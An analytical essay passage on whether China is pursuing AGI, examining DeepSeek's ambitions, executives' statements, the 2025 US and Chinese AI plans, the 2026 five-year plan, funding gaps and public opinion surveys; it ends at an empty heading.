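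Many Americans saw R1 as evidence that China was racing to build AGI, evidence the U.S.-China commission had lacked two months earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did want to build AGI and had said so since 2023. Chinese leaders welcomed his success, but afterwards they mostly called for wider use of AI.

### How each country received R1

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". People who made this comparison usually wanted the United States to build more, but investors sold shares in chip companies, partly because they thought developers might need fewer chips than expected.

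American AI companies soon used DeepSeek to lobby for quite different policies. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI claimed in its submission that China meant to overtake the United States by 2030. That date presumably came from China's 2017 plan, so it is weak evidence of when China hoped to reach AGI. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work, while Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls.

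Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, state television showed him at a policy symposium among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state companies. The market fall came a week later, so it can't have prompted the invitation. In February he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs.

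The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate treats these meetings as serious state recognition. The sceptic replies that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to companies that make hardware, such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD, and that the main message was that the government's crackdown on technology companies had ended. Li's symposium was about his annual report to the legislature, in which he called for wide use of large models and for phones and computers with AI. Liang doesn't seem to have received help with AGI from Li, if he asked for it.

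Chinese companies and government offices rushed to connect their systems to DeepSeek's models, which were soon available in products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis, calls much of this adoption a fad, though some corporate customers stayed.

The effect on confidence may have lasted longer. In *Topology of "China AI"*, Afra Wang interviewed an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, who said that before DeepSeek's breakthrough, leading professors had despaired of closing the software gap. He also said that Guangdong, Liang's home province, sent representatives to Liang's hometown and held Party meetings about how it had lost him to Hangzhou. The reaction combined pride in original Chinese work with ordinary competition between provinces, and people could feel both without thinking AGI was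 close.

### What company leaders say they want

In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview about why his hedge fund was starting an AI company, Liang had described AGI as probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money by applying technology that others invented, and that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data.

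Several other company leaders have said they want AGI, and at least one prominent chief executive has been much more doubtful:

| Speaker | When | Statement | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | "Our destination is AGI" | Chan |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | By early 2025 | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | ChinaTalk |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | By early 2025 | Zhipu must "plan for AGI based on large models" | ChinaTalk |
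| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | "AI will certainly not stop at AGI" | Chan |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | By February 2026 | "Our original goal is to explore what AGI ultimately is" | Chan |
| Robin Li, Baidu | By early 2025 | "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" | ChinaTalk |

Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of 1934–35. The comparison suggests a long struggle. Chan finds that Chinese executives in general don't offer the very short timelines common among American executives.

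Wu's September speech is the hardest to interpret as being about general-purpose AI. He defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said that the industry now regarded it as a certainty. He expected it to be followed by a superintelligence that surpasses people and improves itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner had described the same sequence, but he feared its effect on the balance of power. Wu had earlier described AGI in commercial terms, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. Alibaba sells cloud computing and would benefit greatly if its customers believed him.

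Liang's most detailed statements come from a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, a transcript of which spread on Chinese social media that July. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, so individual remarks should be treated with some caution. But the main message is well supported. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported from a separate source that Liang repeatedly told the investors he was committed to AGI.

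In the excerpts translated by The Low Down, an Asian business newsletter, Liang said that AGI would arrive gradually, with no critical point, but that progress might speed up because AI can help with AI research. He wanted each DeepSeek model to help his staff build the next one faster. He thought the main obstacle was that models can't yet keep learning after training, and that nobody in the world had found a method that worked.

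So Liang accepts a version of recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't conclude that the winner will take all, at least in business. He told the investors that only time and cost separate AI companies, and that none of them could take most of the profit. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, he expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now while China drove down the price of AI. But he was discussing markets, and someone could believe all this and still think a lead of a few months would matter in a war.

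### Catching up as a strategy

In January 2026 several leading Chinese AI figures debated the subject at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit at Tsinghua University. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and do better in some areas, as they did with electric cars. Yang Qiang, another speaker, compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies built leading consumer products such as WeChat. He called AI "a tool" and expected Chinese ingenuity to push it to the limit.

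Chan uses these remarks to explain why Chinese discussions of AGI usually lack the American idea of a single winner. If China can catch up after another country builds AGI first, coming second is tolerable. Yang combined this argument with the view that AGI is a tool, but Yao's argument doesn't depend on that view, because someone could expect AGI to be far more than a tool and still think China could copy it.

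Liang disagrees with relying on this strategy. In 2024 he said that Chinese AI couldn't follow forever and that some Chinese companies had to work at the technical frontier, even if it was expensive. But the two positions overlap, because Liang also thinks technology has few lasting secrets. He said that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed could not stop others from catching up.

The examples are the weak point in the catch-up argument, because electric cars and messaging apps did not help to design their successors. If AI improves itself in the way that Wu and Liang expect, copying might be too slow, and China's record in manufacturing doesn't show whether it would be.

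### How much of the talk comes from Silicon Valley

Much of the vocabulary clearly comes from the United States. Liang uses the English acronym "AGI" in Chinese interviews, and Wu says "ASI" for artificial superintelligence. Tang Jie has spoken of research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems under control when they are smarter than people. The Hangzhou journalist Shen (2026), in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* ("Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis, two men betting on AGI"), traced the idea to London instead, presenting an early slogan of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, to solve AI and then use it to solve everything else, as the intellectual source of every AGI company.

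Afra Wang thinks that few people in China believe in AGI as superintelligence, and that founders often use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies. The engineer she interviewed agreed, and could name perhaps only Liang as a true believer. He pointed to DeepSeek's "sparse" models, which use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. He said Liang is convinced that AGI must work this way because the human brain does. But sparse models also save computing power, so a company with few chips would want them anyway.

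In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian found something similar in a much larger group. The wiki belongs to "Way to AGI", a Chinese online community that claims 8 million members. Of the 129 foreign sources the wiki recommends, Qian counted only three that focus explicitly on AGI, while many are investors or executives. Among hundreds of documents, she found just two articles about AGI as a concept. Members could learn to build and sell simple chatbots, and some teachers made their money by selling courses.

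This is good evidence that "AGI" has become a business buzzword in China, but we can't learn much from it about people who train large models, because most of the wiki's users are hobbyists and job-seekers. Qian also calls Zhipu the only Chinese start-up besides DeepSeek that openly claims an interest in AGI, overlooking Moonshot and MiniMax.

Chinese founders have also left out parts of the American story about AGI. DeepSeek's mission is to unravel the mystery of AGI "with curiosity", and its mission statement does not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity, as ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview. The dangers of AGI apparently never came up during the four-hour investor meeting either. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei present their companies as indispensable to a good future, whereas Liang insists that his researchers are regular people. Tang's interest in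 superalignment shows that not all Chinese founders leave out safety. Their goal can also be sincere even if they borrowed it, since OpenAI's founders weren't the first to want AGI either.

### What the ambition does for hiring and fundraising

Liang says the goal helps him attract and organise researchers. The team behind DeepSeek's 2024 model V2 included nobody who had returned from abroad, and he described his staff as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. He believes publishing their work gives them a sense of accomplishment. By his account, employees by 2026 rarely worked overtime and spent about half their time on research they chose themselves. DeepSeek also pays very well, about as much as TikTok's owner ByteDance according to Fortune (2025), so it's hard to tell how many people joined for the mission.

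Liang's hedge fund paid for everything in DeepSeek's first three years, so Zhu Songchun's complaint that company people talk about AGI to raise money fits that period badly. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. When he first accepted outside investors, in June 2026, he put in 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, most of the others had to lock up their money for five years, without voting rights, in a partnership he manages. A founder who only wanted to attract investors would probably have offered them better terms.

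The promise of AGI may still have helped to attract investors. The investor Zhu Xiaohu once called AGI advocates "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe. Liang also had a more conventional pitch for doubters, saying that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its existing models.

### Money and the state

The 2026 figures show a large gap between Chinese ambitions and Chinese money, though Chinese start-ups have grown quickly. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic said that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no valuation because it had no outside investors. By June 2026, according to Jiang, Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion, DeepSeek was worth about $59 billion, Moonshot $30 billion and MiniMax almost $18 billion.

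DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its June round. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* compares this with the $65 billion Anthropic had raised the month before and the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. In October, DeepSeek was completing a second round of about $15 billion. Together, its two rounds would equal about 12% of what the two American companies raised in one round each.

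The big technology companies are richer, but they also spend less than their ambitions suggest. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of Amazon's capital spending in 2024.

ChinaTalk's sceptic took such gaps as a sign that Chinese investors didn't believe in AGI. An analyst cited by Outlook Business explains them more simply, saying that DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets when it can't buy the best American chips. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that DeepSeek could also "acquire some noncompliant chips".

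Liang contradicted himself about whether money was holding DeepSeek back. He said in the meeting that high-quality labelled data, which people prepare by hand to train models, was too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital. Later he said that DeepSeek had enough money to expand as fast as possible and that the real limit was time. His decisions since then suggest that money does matter. DeepSeek doubled its October target while talking to investors, and it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). This is what one would expect if DeepSeek had wanted to train much larger models all along and was now finding the means.

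It's less clear that the government shares the goal. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the state's AI investment fund considered leading the June round but put in only about $150 million. That is about 2% of the total, although the fund was the only outside investor allowed to invest directly and keep its voting rights. Officials may have wanted a say in the company more than a large share in it. Liang complained to investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk's analysts don't take this literally, and think he was assuring investors that he would manage their money carefully.

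State money was more prominent in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round. This is a step towards the concentration of resources that ChinaTalk had said might change its view of China. But $15 billion is modest by American standards, and DeepSeek was preparing to go public, so state investors could have joined simply because they expected a profit.

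Chan suggests watching whether Chinese companies stop giving their models away. If Beijing were racing to AGI, he would expect it to favour closed models that Americans couldn't copy, but it promotes open ones. Open models also win users abroad, which a government competing for influence would want, so this sign isn't conclusive either. American officials already considered DeepSeek a risk. Two days before news of the October round, Washington banned government agencies from using DeepSeek, according to headlines carried by The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, and Beijing answered that it would protect Chinese firms.

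## The national AI plans of 2025

In the summer of 2025 the United States and China each published a national plan for AI. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race". The State Council followed on 26 August with *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. Neither document mentions AGI, although their names suggest that the United States was racing to build it while China focused on applying AI widely. The American plan also says that slow adoption was holding the country back.

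### Counting the words

| Term | American plan | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
| Race, as a noun | 8 | 0 |
| Adoption | 21 | 1 |

The counts exclude tables of contents and translators' notes. The AI Plus column uses CSET's English translation, but a different translation wouldn't change the first row, because the Chinese original doesn't contain *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

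The American plan uses the word "race" eight times, more than the Chinese plan does. Seven of those uses are in the title and the two-page introduction, and one of the seven refers to the space race. The word appears only once in the 21 pages of recommendations, in a passage about the electricity grid.

The figures for "adoption" reverse the usual contrast, but they exaggerate the difference. Chinese officials mostly wrote *yingyong* ("application" or "use"), which appears more than thirty times in nine pages. A few of the American uses of "adoption" concern other things, such as technical standards and apprenticeships. Both documents are largely about getting people to use AI.

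White House officials thought the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, rather than a lack of models or tools. They wanted American industry to develop a "try-first" culture. They also compared AI to "general-purpose technologies of the past", as Chinese officials often do, and called AI systems "essential tools". The day after AI Plus came out, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) used almost the same phrase to describe China's view of AI.

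Chinese officials expected more from AI than the word "tool" suggests. The State Council wrote of "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and profound changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes move a society from one stage of history to the next. The State Council also set a competitive goal, though it didn't use the word "race". It wanted China to "take the lead" in integrating AI widely by 2027.

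### Aims and targets

The American plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His officials said that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the introduction, has a similar idea of winning, in which the world runs on American technology. A country can lead this contest without building AGI. The plan sets no end point for the race and no numerical targets for AI capability or adoption.

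The State Council wanted the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also aimed for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, which is much more ambitious than what the State Council wrote. The State Council never said what the 90% is a percentage of, and its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables. If officials count anyone who owns a phone with AI features, China could get most of the way to the target through ordinary phone upgrades. The target doesn't distinguish between these upgrades and far bigger achievements, such as a factory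 rebuilding its production around AI.

Local officials have already tried to outdo the national figures. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government promised to pass 70% in 2026, a year early, and 80% in 2027. Chinese cities had similarly copied national goals from the 2017 plan into their own documents. The numbers are therefore better evidence of what local officials expect to be judged on than of how much AI people will be using.

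### How the two governments planned to get there

American officials mainly wanted to remove obstacles for private companies. They proposed faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, and a review of regulations that might slow AI down. Abroad, they wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications while tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

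The State Council relied more on the state. It asked for public investment, government purchasing, national bases for testing applications, and cheap computing power that everyone could use. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body whose officials had compared AI to the steam engine, in charge of coordination. It also wanted AI to help with public-security warnings and police work, as officials had in 2017.

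The American and Chinese plans share several methods. Both governments promised to retrain workers, teach AI skills and release more scientific data. They also wanted to let companies experiment without breaking rules, and they supported open models, which anyone can download and modify. White House officials said such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. China's State Council suggested that universities give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

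The two governments differed most clearly in how they wrote about other countries. The American plan refers repeatedly to adversaries and rivals, but the words "China" and "Chinese" appear only five times in its body and never in the introduction, which declares the race. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) still describes it as a plan for supremacy in the race with China. That reading is fair because the plan's recommendations include testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

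The State Council named no rival, called AI an "international public good", and offered to help countries of the Global South build up their own AI. But the United States wanted many of the same countries to buy American technology, so the two offers compete, even though only the United States described them that way. The State Council's call for breakthroughs in AI chips is also easier to understand given that the United States had restricted China's supply.

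The race narrative probably didn't produce most of the American plan. Trump had opposed Biden's AI rules before his officials wrote the plan, and they used the race to justify getting rid of those rules. They also wanted to delete references to diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk, which has no obvious connection to beating China. Rivalry probably mattered more for the chip measures and for a proposal to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Collecting intelligence is a sensible response to Michael Kuiken's fear of a Chinese surprise, and much cheaper than a Manhattan Project.

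### The Genesis Mission

Four months later, Trump did compare a national AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He made the comparison in an executive order signed on 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to combine the computing power and scientific data of its national laboratories. Researchers would use these resources to train AI models for science and build agents that could test hypotheses.

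Trump compared his AI initiative to the Manhattan Project, as the U.S.-China commission had done a year earlier. The commission had asked for AGI, whereas Trump wanted faster research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. His goal was close to the first item in AI Plus, where the State Council had already asked for large scientific models, open datasets and AI-driven research.

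Genesis could still contribute to AGI, since agents that do scientific research might also help improve AI. But someone who expected AI to remain a tool could support the programme for its scientific results alone. The Manhattan Project comparison is therefore weak evidence that the government had adopted the commission's goal.

### Xi's instructions in April 2025

Xi had given his own instructions on AI before either plan came out. On 25 April 2025, he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua summarised his speech in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), with the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications" in the headline. Xi called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and he wanted it to upgrade industry and change how scientists work. The published summary does not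 mention AGI.

Xi also wanted China to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI, in CSET's translation. The Chinese word for "moment" here, *xianji*, refers to the advantage of acting early. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, ran under a line about China trying to gain a "first-mover advantage". The newspaper's editors were therefore willing to present AI as a competition, even to English-speaking readers.

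Xi admitted that China had gaps to close and told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He invoked the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", a Party phrase for putting ministries, companies and laboratories to work on one national goal. The phrase was as close as he came to calling for a crash programme, and its most concrete use in the summary is for chips and software whose supply foreigners can't cut off. That fits Kyle Chan's view that China's real Manhattan Project is for semiconductors.

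The Jamestown Foundation calls the session a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon", because it came three months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success may well have made Chinese leaders more confident, but Xi's words in 2025 don't show that he had changed his mind about AGI. He had also asked for superiority and breakthroughs in basic theory in 2018, before DeepSeek existed.

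### The clause in the five-year plan

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which does contain the disputed term. The plan calls for innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and groups of cooperating AI systems, in a sentence that ends with a promise to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, quotes the Chinese text and complains that "the most important invention in the history of mankind" got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

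Analysts disagreed about how new the clause was. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls it the first major one since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. The same Chinese term was already in the 2017 plan, so Trivium can only be right if the term meant something different then.

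The term's meaning may have changed. In 2017, few people outside the field had reason to connect the term with a race. By 2026, Alibaba's chief executive had used it in a widely discussed speech to mean systems that match human intelligence. The drafters of the five-year plan must have known that many readers would understand it that way.

Another passage in the plan supports translating the term as AGI. It separately calls for developing "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries. If "general AI" meant only today's large models, the plan would have little reason to call for exploring paths to it. The term probably refers to something more advanced, though the plan doesn't say it must match people across most tasks.

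However, the phrase "exploring pathways" is cautious. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that it implies neither a timeline nor confidence in any one approach. It also matches what Song-Chun Zhu and other Chinese scientists have asked for, since they doubt that language models alone will be enough. The plan's drafters may have understood what AGI meant but not expected it before 2030, which is a simpler explanation than the forum post's claim that they didn't understand the term.

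Other readers disagreed about how ambitious the plan was for AI in general. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan mentions artificial intelligence (AI) more than 50 times*. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) nevertheless called the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many successful models. Both observations can be right, because officials can put AI into dozens of ordinary programmes without promising a dramatic breakthrough. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the plan also gives priority to preparing the Chinese military for warfare that relies on AI and autonomous systems.

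### Has AGI become central to Beijing's strategy?

Before the five-year plan came out, the Jamestown Foundation had argued that AGI was already central, saying that AI Plus had "codified AGI-linked targets". The State Council's only numerical targets are for smart devices and agents. Jamestown reaches its conclusion by treating agents and large models as a form of AGI.

Jamestown goes beyond the Chinese text in one place, where it describes the "AI-native" companies the State Council wanted as having operating logics "rooted in general intelligence". The State Council described their structure and operations only as "based on AI", without the word "general". Jamestown also cites a June 2025 meeting at which industry ministry officials called for both general and industry-specific large models. There "general" means not specific to one industry, so the phrase has little to do with human-level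 AI.

Jamestown is right that Beijing wants advanced research as well as adoption, a point many of Jamestown's opponents overlook. In AI Plus, the State Council asked for new model architectures, more basic theory and better technology for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also encouraged scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories", repeating a phrase Xi had used in 2018. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.

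Chan argues that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. He compares AI Plus to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet use through the economy, and remarks that nobody "won" the internet. He is right that AI Plus and Xi's session don't mention AGI. But he wrote in February 2026, a month before the five-year plan, which does mention it.

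Chan's reading of the 2023 People's Daily article on general AI is also open to doubt. Like ChinaTalk's sceptic, he cites it as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. In the passage he translates, however, general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences "in a human-like way". The more modest example that follows is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, which sounds much like a large model. The writer seems to have used one name for both today's systems and something more human-like, so neither side can rely heavily on the article.

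The comparison with electricity may also be too weak. Before the legislature met, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology", and expected planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* is closer to Chan's reading, arguing that the finished plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and puts broad use ahead of frontier research. The disagreement is partly about degree, since officials can think AI is more important than any earlier technology and still expect to benefit from it in the same way, by using it everywhere.

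The Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying says China is following a "general-purpose infrastructure path". This describes AI Plus well, since it includes a national computing network, shared data and public platforms for industry. Lu also claims that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is harder to defend after March 2026, because the new five-year plan mentions general-purpose models separately.

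On the published evidence, Beijing supports research that might lead to AGI, but it hasn't organised its national strategy around getting there first. None of these documents gives AGI a deadline, a budget or an agency responsible for building it, whereas AI adoption has targets and a coordinating commission. Beijing is still openly competing for leadership in AI, so there is a race of some kind. The documents don't show what Xi privately expects, and a government might leave its most important project out of a public plan.

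### Would a secret sprint be visible?

Chan proposed three signs that would show Beijing was sprinting towards AGI, whatever it said in public: it would import as many good chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control, and stop companies from giving their best models away. In February 2026 he saw none of these signs.

The evidence on chips hasn't changed much since. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed the sales. The USCC's *China Bulletin* noted in April 2026 that Chinese leaders were pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. As with the earlier H20 dispute, these actions could reflect fear of depending on an American supplier, so they are stronger evidence against a sprint to AGI this year than against a long-term plan to build it on Chinese chips.

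Chan found no sign that the government was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. China is developing a national computing network, which the State Council also asked for in AI Plus. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has described the network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. The State Council's interest in ultra-large clusters is more suggestive of centralisation, but it asked for the technology and didn't order one giant cluster for a single developer.

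The main reason to reconsider is the state money in DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round, but there the state was investing in a promising company, not collecting other companies' chips. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips is also small compared with the American clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that Brookings describes.

Open models are the sign most likely to change. Brookings reported in early 2026 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. But there were reports that year that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models. Since anyone abroad can download an open model, a serious limit would probably force companies to keep their best models closed or release them late.

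Such a rule would be the first of Chan's signs to appear, but Beijing is only considering it. Beijing might also have other reasons for the rule, such as wanting something to bargain with, as it did with rare earths, or worrying about hackers using Chinese models. The rule would be evidence of a sprint only if it specifically covered the strongest models and came with a push to build even stronger ones.

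A more basic weakness is that Chan's three signs are useful for detecting a Chinese Manhattan Project but could miss a race led by companies that the government quietly helps. American companies own their data centres, and the White House encourages open models while promising to win a race. Two of the signs would therefore suggest that the American government isn't racing towards AGI either. In a sense that's true, because private companies are doing most of the work. Chan concludes only that there is no "all-out, state-driven rush" in China.

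Spending is a better guide to that kind of race. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. DeepSeek's two funding rounds that year totaled about $22 billion. The comparison is rough, since the American companies also run large cloud businesses and DeepSeek is only one developer, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with an equal race.

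### Choice or necessity?

The gap might also explain why China stresses diffusion. A country that can't match the biggest training runs has good reason to say that they matter less than using AI well. Brookings thinks China's approach comes partly from necessity, because American export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on computing power alone.

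This explains the companies' engineering well. Chinese developers have worked hard on sparse models like DeepSeek's and on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Alibaba's techniques can halve the memory a model needs, and Moonshot has built similar savings into training. Some companies may also have saved computing power through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation, because Chinese companies have also published real innovations.

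Necessity explains government policy less well. Internet Plus dates from 2015 and the application-heavy national AI plan from 2017, while the broad chip controls came in October 2022. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the new five-year plan is the first since those controls, but that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. The chip shortage may have strengthened Beijing's preference for diffusion, but can't have created that preference. A shortage of money is harder to rule out by dates alone, because Chinese companies already had less to spend than American ones in 2017.

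The American plan is also evidence against a purely economic explanation for China's emphasis on adoption. The United States had the richest AI companies and access to the best chips, and its officials still called for faster adoption in hospitals, government offices and the military. Governments have reasons to want this whatever they think about AGI, including growth and better public services. So China's emphasis on adoption doesn't need a special explanation, although its relative silence about a decisive breakthrough might.

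Beijing has also made the chip shortage somewhat worse by choice. More H200s would have helped Alibaba and DeepSeek train larger models. Beijing could reasonably put its own chip industry first if it expected AI to matter for decades, but it would probably have accepted dependence on American chips if it thought the next two years would decide everything.

Funding will be a better test than chips of what has held China back, because Washington can't stop Beijing from spending its own money. In AI Plus, the State Council promised more "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait many years for a return. If that money starts paying for training runs on the American scale, a lack of funding was probably holding China back more than its official documents suggest.

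## What surveys show about public attitudes

Beijing wants adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027, and surveys suggest the Chinese public is willing. More than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, according to figures Zilan Qian quotes in Asterisk magazine. But these answers are about products people can already use. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI that surpasses people but have hardly asked the Chinese public.

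### Attitudes to the AI people already use

The 85% and 45% come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from a Stanford University institute. Ipsos asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The Index warns that the Chinese results came from Ipsos but may not appear in its published reports, so they are harder to check. They do fit results from 2022, when 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed with the statement. The Index reports a nine-point rise in China since then.

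A second large study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Its Chinese results are also largely positive, with 92% accepting or approving of AI, 68% willing to trust it, and only 10% believing its risks outweigh its benefits. But 67% are concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% say they have experienced or seen some.

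The public relations firm Edelman got a much lower figure for China when it asked about using more AI. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports that 54% of people in China embraced greater use, still three times the American share.

The most useful comparison on jobs is S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). The company surveyed 2,500 adult internet users in the United States in March 2025 and 1,000 in China that June, asking both groups how much they agreed with the same statement about losing their own job to AI.

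| What people were asked | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% agree | Under 45% agree | Asterisk |
| Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% | Asterisk |
| Use AI intentionally at work | 88% | 48% | Asterisk |
| Embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% | Semafor |
| "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job" | 47% agree | 45% agree | S&P Global |

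Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans, but they seem just as afraid of losing their jobs to it. The two-point difference in the last row could easily be chance, since S&P Global gives a margin of error of about three points for China and two for the United States.

The age pattern differs between the two countries, however. In the United States, young people worry most, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24 agreed with S&P Global's statement, compared with 35% of those aged 55 and over. In China, the oldest group was the one in which 55% agreed. Young Chinese adults were also much less likely than young Americans to agree strongly.

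Citigroup found a similar mixture in its own survey in China. Most respondents believed AI would replace many jobs, but they were more divided about their own job security, and a majority thought AI could improve their earning opportunities. Heavy users in particular tended to hold both views. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* also reports growing public anxiety about AI, based on Chinese search data.

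Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than people in most other countries surveyed. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results of a Pew Research Center survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and June 2026. In the United States, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, making it the third most pessimistic country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In 2024, Pew found that 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Pessimism may have grown, but the seven-point difference could also come from changes in question wording or survey method.

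### What Americans think about the race

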